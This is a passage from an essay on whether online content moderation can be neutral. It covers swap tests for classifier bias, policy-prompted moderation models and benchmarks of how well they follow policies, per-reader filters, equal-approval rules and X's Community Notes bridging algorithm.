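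Some differences in verdicts come from the language of the test sentences. One of HateCheck's hateful templates produces the sentences "I really am just going to murder that woman" and "I really am just going to murder that trans person." Half of all people are women, so "that woman" is an ordinary way to refer to someone who has annoyed the speaker, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the person being trans. When DeepSeek's model treated only the sentence about the woman as an attack on an individual, it may have been responding to a real difference in meaning. The measured gap for women could therefore come partly from the templates, though this doesn't justify the verdict on "Women are just so sickening."

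The objection is weaker when the sides are political. Rozado points out that people do not generally regard Democrats as more disadvantaged than Republicans, so the usual reason for protecting vulnerable groups does not explain why OpenAI's filter protected Democrats more. It is also hard to think of a reason to score "Supporters of the bill are idiots" differently from "Opponents of the bill are idiots", unless one camp has been facing violence.

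Defenders of swap tests can accept that some pairs deserve different verdicts and still treat symmetry as the default. This position requires only that operators publish the pairs on which their classifiers give different verdicts, and explain or correct each difference. Rozado is stricter and calls unequal treatment of demographic groups "a slippery slope" that is in most cases contrary to the values of liberal democracies.

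This would separate deliberate differences from accidental ones. No operator who lists sex as a protected characteristic would defend Hy4's leniency towards attacks on women, so this gap is a defect. Leaving out immigrants might be a decision or an oversight, and the operator would have to say which. The forum that treats the comment about the mosque more severely can explain that it takes recent attacks into account.

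Once the forum has said that it treats comments about some places more severely because of recent attacks, other people can check whether it does so consistently. If someone attacks a church or a party's office the following year, the forum should treat comments about that place just as severely. If it doesn't, either recent attacks were not its real reason or it is applying the reason to only one side. Testers can therefore use the stated reason to build new pairs of comments, matched for danger as well as wording.

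Critics can reply that making symmetry the default is itself a choice, because it puts the burden of argument on vulnerable people who ask for more protection. That is true, and an operator who agrees with them could instead start from a list of groups that need special protection, but would have to defend that list too. Publishing the pairs would also help the critics by showing where the classifier gives equal scores to unequal threats.

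## Letting communities and users set the rules

A supplier that sells one classifier to thousands of sites would have to defend every difference in the classifier's verdicts to all of them. If customers write the rules instead, the supplier can serve sites with opposing views without taking a position on mosques, slurs or immigration.

The rule can come from a platform, a community or an individual reader. A platform writes a policy prompt for a language model, often one further trained to check text against a policy, such as Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma or OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. Llama Guard comes with its own list of harms, which an operator can replace, while operators of gpt-oss-safeguard are expected to supply the policy themselves. *CourtGuard* (2026) includes a prompt for gpt-oss-safeguard that lists violating and allowed content. For example, the model must answer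 1 for medical advice without a disclaimer and 0 for general information that recommends seeing a professional. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar model that can also explain its verdicts.

Reddit leaves much of the rule-writing to communities. Volunteers run its forums, called subreddits, and add their own rules to the company's. Bluesky, a social network, goes further and lets outside groups run services that label posts. Readers subscribe to the services they trust and decide whether a label hides a post, puts a warning over it or does nothing.

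### One comment under two policies

Suppose someone writes, "Of course he can't find the mute button. He's a boomer." A public library runs a forum for people learning to use computers, and its policy prompt says:

"Flag comments that demean people because of a characteristic they share with a group, such as age, sex or religion. Jokes and stereotypes count."

A forum for comedy fans has a different one:

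"Flag comments that threaten people, or call for their exclusion, because of a characteristic they share with a group. Jokes and stereotypes do not count."

A model that follows instructions can flag a joke about age for a library and pass the same joke for comedy fans, without needing a view on whether such jokes are acceptable. Operators can assemble many of these policies from standard parts. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) breaks 20 definitions of hate speech into 14 elements, including calls for exclusion and the use of irony or stereotypes.

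Suppose a library's forum bans demeaning comments, and someone posts "Well done, sweetheart! My gran gave up at your age." The policy doesn't settle whether this is demeaning or merely clumsy, so the model has to decide. "Demeaning" is a thick term, meaning that it both describes and evaluates. The library could try to replace it with a description, such as "presents people as less capable than others", but then the model should also flag useful advice like "People over 70 often need longer to learn new software, so go slowly". To allow that advice, the library would have to write "unfairly presents", and the model would have to decide what is fair.

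Real policies leave the same kind of gap, although they are much longer. Bluesky's runs to about 3,000 words and Meta's to about 26,000, according to Majumdar, Paul and colleagues' *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026). They divided Bluesky's policy into 177 rules and gave it to Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. The two models usually chose the same label, but Qwen often passed posts that Gemma called rude. In these cases, Gemma tended to cite the definition of "rude", and Qwen the exceptions to it. When two of the researchers judged which model had decided better, they agreed with each other only 40% of the time.

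### Whether models follow the policy they are given

A supplier can claim to apply other people's norms only if its model does so. Language models learn in training what "toxic" usually means, and *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested how far a prompt can override this. Nine models were given comments from five collections, each labelled under its own definition of toxicity, hate or offence. The models first classified the comments without a definition. Adding definitions, examples or both corrected only 34.8% of their mistakes, and only 20.8% of the mistakes they had made with more than 90% confidence.

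The definitions did affect the models' judgments, however. The share of comments they flagged fell 7 to 12 percentage points below the correct share when the researchers swapped in a narrow definition from another collection, and rose 9 to 13 points above it with the broadest definitions. The models' average stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whichever definition they received, so an operator who has written the wrong rule will not be able to tell from the model's confidence.

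A "mistake" in this experiment is an answer that differs from the annotators' label, and the annotators may not always have followed the definition. One borrowed definition gave slightly better accuracy than the collections' own definitions (82.6% against 82.0%). Some of the mistakes that prompts failed to correct may therefore have been errors in the labels. Most of the models were also old by 2026.

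Casanova and colleagues also asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, and measured how closely the explanation matched each collection's definition of toxicity. On the same collection, models with closer explanations tended to be more accurate. This suggests that a forum with conventional norms will get more accurate moderation than one with unusual norms, even if both buy the same product and write equally clear policies.

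*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models apply policies when they can't rely on their training. It includes policies written for 1,000 invented conversations between users and chatbots. The simplest policies contain separate rules, harder ones add exceptions and conditions, and the hardest express everything in fictional concepts that the policy itself defines. The table shows how often two models identified exactly the rules that a conversation broke.

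| Model | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Fictional concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (larger version) | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The test is strict, because a conversation broke about six rules on average and a single error counted as failure. Real policies also rarely use invented vocabulary. OpenAI's safeguard model did much better when it judged one rule at a time, reaching 42.3% with exceptions and conditions but only 8.0% with fictional concepts. Its trouble with exceptions therefore came largely from handling a whole policy at once, which an operator can avoid by paying for a separate query for each rule.

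The policy makes a clear difference on real posts. Majumdar and colleagues labelled 1,000 random Bluesky posts and compared several systems' labels with their own. Google's Gemini 3.5, with the full policy, reached an F1 of 0.60, while Bluesky's existing moderation reached 0.22. Models that received only short descriptions of the labels flagged far more posts than the researchers did, and adding detailed rules roughly halved the number of flags. An operator who writes only "flag rude posts" will therefore tend to get a stricter forum than one who spells out the exceptions. The exact scores are uncertain because only 27 of the posts broke the policy.

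Training a model specifically for moderation did not make it better at following Bluesky's rules. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.24 with Bluesky's policy, while the general-purpose model Meta built it from scored 0.44. Meta trained Llama Guard on one list of harms, and Majumdar and colleagues conclude that this made it hard to steer towards another. But Shieldstral, a model trained to accept different policies, also did worse than its general-purpose counterpart, and flagged 34% of the random posts.

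The problem also affects images. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found that image classifiers often recognise risky content but do not reliably change their classifications when the policy changes. In *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), models could partly identify the relevant evidence in posts with images, but often failed to work out what the rules implied.

### What a community's written rules leave out

Communities that can write their own rules often write similar ones. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (2025) found that respect for others was among the most common topics of subreddit rules, along with spam and poor-quality posts. According to *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026), the typical subreddit adopts a basic civility rule early and rarely departs from it. Communities differ more in how they apply such rules, and a model can learn little about that from a rule's text.

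*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) tested whether models could identify which of a subreddit's rules, if any, a comment broke. GPT-5.2 scored 55.0% when it was given only the comment and used extended reasoning, whereas always answering "no rules broken" would have scored 50%. Another model, Jev, improved by 5 to 22 points across three tests when it was also given similar cases that moderators had already decided. Past decisions evidently contain some of what the written rules omit. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) likewise found that language models struggle with community-specific rules that go beyond near-universal ones against incivility and hate speech.

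Moderators of the same community also disagree. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 subreddits that publish their logs, many of them political. In about one case in seven, one moderator approved a comment and another removed it. Given a subreddit's description and rules, the best of six language models reached an F1 of 0.61 on undisputed cases and 0.51 on disputed ones. Half of the cases had ended in approval and half in removal, so guessing would score about 0.5.

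Much of the disagreement was between people and simple bots. In 87% of disputed sequences, a bot acted first and a human made the final decision, usually to restore something the bot had removed. One bot deleted a comment that began "fellow europoor here" because its list of racist words included "europoor", which the commenter was using to describe himself. Another enforced a ban on discussing transgender topics by searching for "tren", and removed a comment containing the word "entrenched". The communities had chosen these filters themselves, so letting communities choose their tools does not guarantee that the tools will do what they want. A language model would probably avoid both mistakes, and the models in the study did nearly as well on cases where humans had overruled bots as on undisputed ones.

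### A filter for each reader

If moderators can't agree on a community's norm, each reader could have their own. But few people will write a moderation policy for themselves, so *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues, 2026) presents PRISM, a system that infers readers' sensitivities from the comments they flag. It keeps a threshold between 0 and 1 for each reader on ten dimensions, including insult, dehumanisation and violence. New readers start with the population's median thresholds.

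When a comment arrives, a language model acting as a manager passes it to one or more of three "experts", a sociologist, a linguist and a psychologist. These are also language models, each given a profile of the reader and instructions to look for different things. If their assessments differ, the manager can call a "ghost" that imitates the reader. A final model combines the assessments and decides whether to show or hide the comment.

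If the reader flags a comment, the system looks for every dimension on which the comment was less severe than her threshold, and lowers that threshold:

new threshold = (1 − α) × old threshold + α × severity

Here α is the learning rate, which falls from about 0.3 for a new reader to 0.1 after 100 ratings. If a new reader's threshold for insults is 0.6 and she flags a comment with a severity of 0.4, her threshold drops to 0.54. For a reader with 100 ratings, it would drop only to 0.58. If a reader doesn't flag a comment whose severity is more than 0.1 above her threshold, the same formula raises the threshold.

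However, a flag doesn't show what the reader objected to. If a new reader flags a comment that is insulting but not at all violent, the formula also lowers her threshold for violence, from 0.6 to 0.42. Later ratings may correct this, but until then the system treats her as more sensitive to violence than she has indicated.

Gajewska and colleagues tested PRISM on existing data instead of live users. They chose 100 people, from very strict to very lenient, who had each labelled 10 to 25 comments for a research project on hate speech. Over 1,702 judgements, PRISM's verdicts matched the individuals' labels with an F1 of 81.5%, averaged over hateful and neutral comments. A single rule based on the average profile scored 61.8%. One language model given each person's profile but no team of experts scored 74.5%, so most of the gain came from the profile.

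The result is promising but less decisive than the gap suggests. PRISM caught 750 of the 752 comments that people had considered hateful, but it also hid 311 of the 950 they had not, about a third. The test covered 1,702 judgements, or 17 per person, so it may have included ratings that had already shaped the profiles. In a separate test that held ratings back, personal profiles still outperformed the single rule after only two ratings. Gajewska and colleagues report that a conventional classifier without profiles scored 80.5% in a 2023 study of the same collection, although that score may not be directly comparable with PRISM's. The annotators had also said what they considered hate speech, which may differ from what they would want hidden.

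### Where the choice goes

Whoever writes a policy prompt chooses the definition, as Hartmann and colleagues pointed out, but doesn't settle every part of it. The library decided that jokes count, but whether "sweetheart" was demeaning depended on the model. PRISM's readers set their own thresholds, but its makers chose the ten dimensions, and a language model rates how dehumanising a comment is.

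Defaults matter even more, because many people never change them. If 9,000 of a site's 10,000 readers keep the default filter, whoever chose it has set the policy for all 9,000. A default set at PRISM's median would hold a small group that attracts a lot of abuse to the tolerance of people who attract little, so it is less neutral than it may look. A site could make new readers choose a setting before they see any comments, but it would still have to decide what the options are and which comes first.

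Some people also object to delegation itself. A believer who thinks that nobody should mock his prophet in public wants the mockery removed for everyone, and a filter that hides it only from him doesn't do that. The supplier can reasonably answer that people should decide for themselves what to read, but that answer, like Feinberg's, is a liberal one.

### Harm that a reader cannot see

Filters for individual readers work best against offence, which a post causes only in people who read it. They do little to protect a person from harm caused by what others read. Suppose posts on a town's forum falsely claim that a pharmacist waters down children's medicine. She can spare herself distress by filtering out every post that mentions her, but parents will still read the posts and take their prescriptions elsewhere. The filter also hides what she would need to see to answer the claim or go to the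 police. If other targets do the same, moderators will no longer get reports from the people most likely to make them.

Other readers could filter the posts too, but those likely to believe the rumour probably wouldn't choose a strict filter. Protecting the pharmacist therefore requires a rule that applies to everyone on the forum.

Gajewska and colleagues accept that personal filters can shift the work of staying safe from the platform to the victims, who may already be exhausted. They propose that platforms stay responsible for baseline safety by filtering severe content unless a reader opts out, and that personal profiles apply only to borderline cases. They also suggest that readers could subscribe to profiles maintained by civil society organisations, so that nobody has to read and flag abuse to train a filter. But the platform would still have to decide what counts as severe, and people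 disagree about that too.

### Communities whose norms are harsh

Local control is most appealing when outsiders misread a community's language. In *Suum Cuique*, Khalid, Rusert and Srinivasan (2022) note that "autistic" is a derogatory word on most of Reddit, but members of r/wallstreetbets, a forum about risky investments, use it to describe themselves. For each of several communities, they trained a classifier on its comments to estimate how typical a sentence is of that community. They argue that sentences typical of a community should not count as taboo there. Using this method, they found that commonly used collections of "offensive" tweets contained many sentences typical of African-American or South Asian forums.

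The same reasoning would excuse a racist forum, where racist slurs are typical too. The joke on r/wallstreetbets may also humiliate an autistic investor, and it doesn't help him that most members enjoy it. He can easily leave, unlike a gay teenager whose school, friends and family all use a forum that treats homosexuality as shameful. Harsh norms are easier to defend when members can easily leave and the people they insult don't have to deal with them elsewhere on the platform.

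A supplier that applies any policy it receives will eventually be asked to enforce one like "Flag comments that speak well of same-sex couples." Enforcing it would help silence people, but refusing would mean the supplier has norms of its own. The supplier could refuse only policies that break the law, but then its decision would depend on the country. Most suppliers will want some limit, and once they have one, they can claim neutrality only among the policies they allow.

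### Why it still matters who decides

Defenders of delegation can concede all of this and reply that they want the right people to make the contested choice and never expected it to disappear. A town that takes over planning decisions from a distant ministry still has to disappoint somebody, but the people affected can now argue with those responsible.

*Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared how registered users, an AI system and professional moderators judged the same uncivil comments on an American news publisher's site. The 863 users would have published about two-thirds of the comments. Their decisions were closer to the AI system's initial sorting than to the professionals' final verdicts, and the groups disagreed most over hate speech. Letting users decide would therefore have changed what appeared on the site, but it would not necessarily have protected the people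 under attack, because registered users and targets are different groups.

Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to Perspective to define toxicity together with the communities it affects, through an open and documented process. They do not require consensus, but they want lasting disagreements between groups recorded rather than averaged away. By that standard, how much delegation helps depends on who writes the rules, and on Reddit that usually means the moderators. Alipour and colleagues counted 783 human moderators over five years in the 24 subreddits they studied, and complaints about moderators and their rules were a prominent theme in the disputed comments.

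Even so, a rule written by a few volunteers has advantages over a slant hidden in a supplier's training data. Members can read it, and a bad rule affects one forum instead of thousands. Someone who thinks the library is too strict about jokes can ask the librarian to change a sentence of the rule, and if she agrees, the change can apply that afternoon.

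## Looking for verdicts that opposing sides accept

A librarian who rewrites her forum's rule to please one member may annoy another. She could instead look for the rule that people on both sides of a dispute are most willing to accept. On this view, a rule is neutral when both sides accept it equally, even if it expresses values and removes more comments from one side.

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, makes this idea precise as "maximum equal approval", which he proposed for chatbots. Under his definition, a chatbot asked about a controversial topic should give the answer that the same percentage of each side approves of, with that percentage as high as possible. People judge only whether the answer fairly includes their view among others, so they can approve of it without agreeing with it. Stray adapted this test from Wikipedia's policy of writing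 from a "neutral point of view".

### Choosing a rule by equal approval

Suppose the newspaper with the thread about halving immigration drafts two policy prompts. Rule A flags anything that demeans immigrants, and Rule B flags personal insults against anyone. The editors then survey equal numbers of readers from each side.

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents of the bill who approve | 90% | 55% |
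| Supporters of the bill who approve | 30% | 54% |
| Average | 60% | 54.5% |
| Gap between the sides | 60 points | 1 point |

Choosing by average approval gives rule A, and choosing by equal approval gives rule B. As with pooled raters, the average depends on the size of each group, and rule A wins whenever opponents of the bill are more than about 41% of readers. Equal approval gives rule B whatever the group sizes. Compared with rule A, rule B lowers approval by 35 points among opponents and raises it by 24 among supporters, which will look like a poor choice to anyone who thinks every reader's approval should count the same.

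Equal approval is not enough, since a rule that flagged every third comment might get 5% approval from both sides. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, therefore consider only options on the Pareto frontier, where nobody can raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. From these they choose the option with the smallest approval gap. They could instead choose the option with the highest approval from its less satisfied side. Both methods lead to the same option if one on the frontier has exactly equal approval, but they can lead to different options when editors have only a few drafts to compare.

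The principle is harder to apply to a classifier than to a chatbot. A chatbot's answer can give each side a paragraph, whereas a site either keeps a comment or removes it. If 80% of a bill's opponents and 20% of its supporters want to keep "Anyone who backs this bill is a bigot", and everyone else wants it removed, neither verdict has equal approval from both sides. A warning or a lower ranking might come closer to equal approval. The principle works better for rules and thresholds, which editors can adjust in small steps. Readers would need to see each draft rule with a sample of the verdicts it produces, because people who approve of a rule against "demeaning" comments may dislike how the model applies it.

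The method may work especially well for thresholds. Fisher and colleagues argue that politics has no neutral midpoint, but equal approval requires only a setting that both sides accept at the same rate.

For *Illusory interparty disagreement* (2024), Solomon, Hall and colleagues asked 3,357 Americans which hateful posts they would remove if they ran a platform. Democrats and Republicans were both more willing to remove attacks on Black people and Jews than attacks on white people, and both removed more posts as the language became more severe. The main exception was that only Democrats were more willing to remove attacks on Palestinians than attacks on white people. Democrats were also 10 to 20 percentage points more willing to remove a post in most comparisons.

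The parties thus largely agreed on which posts were worse but disagreed about where to draw the line. If a lower threshold pleases Democrats and displeases Republicans, some intermediate threshold should have roughly equal approval from both. Editors would have to find it by asking members of each party, because participants misjudged their opponents. Democrats, for example, underestimated how often Republicans would remove attacks on Black people.

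Stray and colleagues tested equal approval on chatbot answers with 7,434 Americans and 20 issues, such as abortion and gun control. Participants stated their own position, read answers without knowing which model wrote them, and rated their approval on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to a score from 0 to 1.

| Answer written by GPT-5.4 | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
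| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| One short paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The balanced answers therefore got only slightly less approval than answers that took the reader's own side. On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. This is lukewarm approval, since 0.5 means "neither agree nor disagree" and 0.75 means "agree". Moderation rules may well score lower, because people can ignore an answer they dislike more easily than the removal of their own comment.

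### How Community Notes finds agreement

X's Community Notes, the system in which users correct misleading posts, is a working relative of equal approval. Its algorithm doesn't ask users about their politics, but infers from their ratings who tends to disagree with whom. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the system's original name, give the formula it uses to predict how user *u* will rate note *n*:

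predicted rating = μ + *i*<sub>*u*</sub> + *i*<sub>*n*</sub> + *f*<sub>*u*</sub> × *f*<sub>*n*</sub>

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The baseline μ reflects how favourable ratings are in general, *i*<sub>*u*</sub> how lenient the user is, and *i*<sub>*n*</sub> how helpful the note is regardless of viewpoint. The numbers *f*<sub>*u*</sub> and *f*<sub>*n*</sub> are the positions of the user and the note on an axis. Their product is positive and raises the predicted rating when both are on the same side, and is negative and lowers it when they are on opposite sides.

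Nobody defines the axis in advance. The algorithm fits all the numbers together so that its predictions come close to the real ratings, and people who rate alike end up close together. According to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, the resulting axis in the United States closely matches the division between left and right. The algorithm also penalises large numbers, and the penalty is five times as heavy for the first three terms as for the positions. It therefore explains ratings by viewpoint wherever it can, and a note gets a high *i*<sub>*n*</sub> only if users with different viewpoints like it. In the version Wojcik and colleagues describe, a note counts as helpful if its *i*<sub>*n*</sub> is at least 0.40 and as unhelpful if it is −0.08 or lower. Notes in between need more ratings.

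Suppose that μ is 0.3, that the two sides' users are of average leniency and stand at +1 and −1, and that the penalties are too small to matter. If 90% of one side and 10% of the other find a note helpful, the model fits *i*<sub>*n*</sub> = 0.2 and *f*<sub>*n*</sub> = 0.4, because 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.9 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.1. With *i*<sub>*n*</sub> at 0.2, the note stays hidden. If 95 of its 100 raters came from the side that likes it, 86% of the ratings would be favourable, and the note would have passed Twitter's earlier rule, which required 84%. But *i*<sub>*n*</sub> would still be 0.2, because the formula accounts for the raters' positions. A note that 90% of each side found helpful would get an *i*<sub>*n*</sub> of 0.6 and appear.

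The formula corrects for one side outnumbering the other, but it doesn't always prefer balanced support. In effect, *i*<sub>*n*</sub> measures how someone in the middle of the axis would rate the note. If the two sides are equally far from the middle, this depends on the average of their approval rates. A note with rule A's approval rates (90% and 30%) would get 0.30, and one with rule B's (55% and 54%) would get 0.245. The formula alone would therefore rank the lopsided note higher, although it would show neither. As a further safeguard, X now limits how far a note's own position may be from the middle, as Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) explain in *Two Fault Lines*.

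Bridging methods reward agreement between people who usually disagree, and they can be used to select comments. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) applies one to replies that challenge misinformation. A forum could collect votes on whether to remove comments, score each comment by how much voters who usually disagree agree on removing it, and act only when that score is high. It could then train a classifier to predict the score for new comments without waiting for votes.

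### Results on X

Bridging improved on Twitter's earlier rule in the company's own tests. Wojcik and colleagues report that people who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen under the old rule. Notes chosen by bridging also seemed more helpful than those chosen by simpler methods, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans.

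Later evidence on quality is less clear. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared the months before and after Twitter introduced the formula in February 2022. Ten independent evaluators preferred the later notes on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Contributors split less cleanly into two camps after the change, even though the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%.

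Contributors may have become fairer, or they may have learned which ratings the system rewards. The original algorithm ignored users whose early ratings matched its provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time. In September 2022, Twitter also began basing permission to write notes on how often a user's ratings matched the outcome. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the smaller camp's share of raters then fell from 41.6% to 36.2% and that those who remained in it moved closer to the middle, which the paper interprets as strategic conformity. If this is right, the system produced some of the agreement it measures, and a forum that copied the method should not reward voters for predicting the result.

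### Reasons that opponents could accept

People can also accept a rule for bad reasons. Supporters and opponents of the immigration bill might both approve of a rule because each side expects it to silence the other. Rawls's idea of public reason sets a higher standard. As Stray summarises it, citizens must justify their positions to one another with arguments and evidence that any citizen could reasonably accept.

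Rawls was writing about politics, but an editor can apply the same test to a moderation rule. Supporters of the bill could accept the reason "We remove insults so that everyone can keep arguing," but an atheist could not accept "We remove mockery of the prophet because God sent him" without giving up his atheism. The test is a form of neutrality of justification that also requires editors to offer their reasons to the people who dislike the rule. A rule can pass the test and still be unpopular, and a survey can't show whether the people who reject the rule are being reasonable.

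Public reason can also permit more than one rule. In *Expression at the edge*, Abramitzky, Grossman and colleagues (2026) asked 3,065 American college students whether rules on offensive speech should consider the target's identity. The question gave a reason for considering identity, that speech against marginalised groups can do more harm, and a reason against, that special protection could lead to the selective suppression of unpopular views. About two-thirds of the students said rules should consider identity, and a third said they should not. Someone on either side could take the other side's reason seriously, so public reason permits both rules.

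### Who counts as a side

Equal approval depends on which sides are counted, and whoever chooses the sides can change the result. The editors treated supporters and opponents of the bill as the two sides, but they could have separated recent immigrants from other opponents or added readers who want all immigration to stop.

Stray replies that the sides depend on the issue and that researchers can often find them in data, as Community Notes does. He and his colleagues suggest a criterion based on how many people hold a position, regardless of how plausible it is. If an operator allows *k* sides, the criterion guarantees representation to any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population. With four sides, a group needs at least a quarter of the population.

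Data reduce the operator's discretion but do not remove it. Andreou and Sirivianos fitted the basic formula to 212.9 million ratings and found that adding a second axis, which they interpret as trust in institutions, improved its predictions. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that divided people least on the second axis, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most. Adding the second axis to the formula would not by itself have changed this, because these notes' own terms stayed low. The operator still has to decide whether a note must bridge both divisions or only one, and requiring both would leave even more notes unpublished.

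Counting people also makes any group with enough members a side. On the forum where many members objected to a Black man and a white woman being married, the racists would be a side, and the operator would have to look for a rule that they approved of as often as everyone else did. Stray answers that equal approval rests on the equal dignity of people, not on the equal merit of their ideas, and that factions shut out of democratic politics may turn against it. This argument better supports letting a chatbot describe a repugnant view than letting people who hold that view help decide which comments the couple must read.

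Stray and his colleagues accept that representing some views would be wrong, for example in cases of imminent incitement to violence. An operator therefore has to rule out some views before asking anyone for approval. The principle itself also doesn't prevent two problems. Stray admits that an adversary could make a fringe position look more popular than it is. Slachmuijlder (2025), in *The AI changed my mind. Should it?*, adds that people with better access to AI developers and training data could have too much influence over what counts as neutral.

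### People who see balance as bias

Psychologists have often found that people with strong views see even-handed news coverage as biased against them, which they call the hostile media effect. If both sides of the immigration argument think every fair rule favours their opponents, whether they approve of a rule is weak evidence of whether it is fair.

Stray expects low approval from both sides on the most heated subjects. He suggests that the best available answer about whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might win only 20% approval from each side and would still be the right default. The results for balanced chatbot answers are more encouraging, since approval was nearly equal on average. But on abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side. One participant rejected a balanced answer about school vouchers because "There are not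 two sides of this coin".

The reply shows that operators can still compare rules when everyone is suspicious. But Stray and his colleagues say that neutrality exists to maintain legitimacy and trust, and a rule that 80% of each side rejects does little to maintain either.

People can also withhold approval on purpose. Suppose opponents of the bill prefer rule A and pretend to dislike rule B, so that their reported approval of rule B falls from 55% to 25%. An editor who picks the rule with the higher approval from its less satisfied side would then switch to rule A, which has 30% approval from that side. An editor who picks the rule with the smaller gap would keep rule B. But a side can gain by understating its approval under either method, so editors should not announce in advance exactly how they will use the survey.

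### Groups too small to be a side

Equal approval protects a minority when that minority is one of the sides. If supporters of the bill were only a tenth of the readers, their approval would still count as much as the opponents'. Stray and his colleagues use this to answer critics who say that equal treatment preserves existing inequalities of power. They add that openly favouring the weaker side would drive the other away, and that people often dispute which side is weaker. They therefore start from equal treatment but accept that it may not always be right.

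These replies don't help a group whose members are spread across both sides. Suppose disabled people make up 4% of the bill's supporters and 4% of its opponents. A rule that allows jokes about wheelchair users might win 80% approval from each side, while a rule that forbids such jokes might win 65%. Equal approval then favours allowing the jokes, even if every disabled reader objects. The operator could count disabled people as a separate side, but a group of 4% is guaranteed a place only if there are at least 25 sides, and Stray thinks it may be practical to consider as few as three to five. Protecting such a group requires a reason that doesn't depend on its size, such as Waldron's argument about equal standing.

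Groups also lose influence if few of their members take part. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found that a small, unusually polarised minority of users casts a disproportionate share of the ratings on X. Notes in Greek receive about half as many ratings as notes in general, and X publishes 7.8% of them, compared with 10.9% of all notes. Andreou and Sirivianos calculated that the gap would disappear if Greek notes received as many ratings as others, so recruiting raters would help more than changing the formula. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has warned that community notes could favour dominant political, ethnic or linguistic groups in some places.

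### Agreement on the easy cases

Bridging works best where people already agree. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that, of the notes proposed by March 2025 that called a post misleading, X had shown 12%, classified 3% as unhelpful and reached no verdict on the other 85%. Around the 2024 American election, X showed 6.9% of notes about the election, compared with 14.7% of all notes from the same weeks. It showed 39% of notes about scams. In the later data that Andreou and Sirivianos used, X had shown 27.2% of notes about scams and 6.7% of those about immigration.

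Agreement also takes time. Half of the notes X showed in early 2025 appeared more than 15 hours after the original post. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* finds that people across the political spectrum seem to trust the notes, but that the features behind this trust also make the system less effective on polarising content.

Maximum equal approval always selects the best option available, even if few people like it, so the editors get a rule for every comment. The verdicts of a bridging system like Community Notes have wider support, but the system leaves hard cases to a default, which on X means the post stays up without a note.

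In a comment section, most political disputes would be settled by the default, meaning what the newspaper does with a comment when the two sides disagree. If it removes only the comments that both sides want removed, "go back where you came from" stays up whenever enough supporters of the bill defend it. If it publishes only the comments that both sides accept, each side can veto the other's comments. Neither default is neutral between people who mainly fear abuse and people who mainly fear censorship.

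The editors could at least ask both sides about the default before opening the thread, when nobody knows whose comments will be disputed. Readers who would never agree about a particular comment might still agree that the newspaper should publish any comment they can't agree on.
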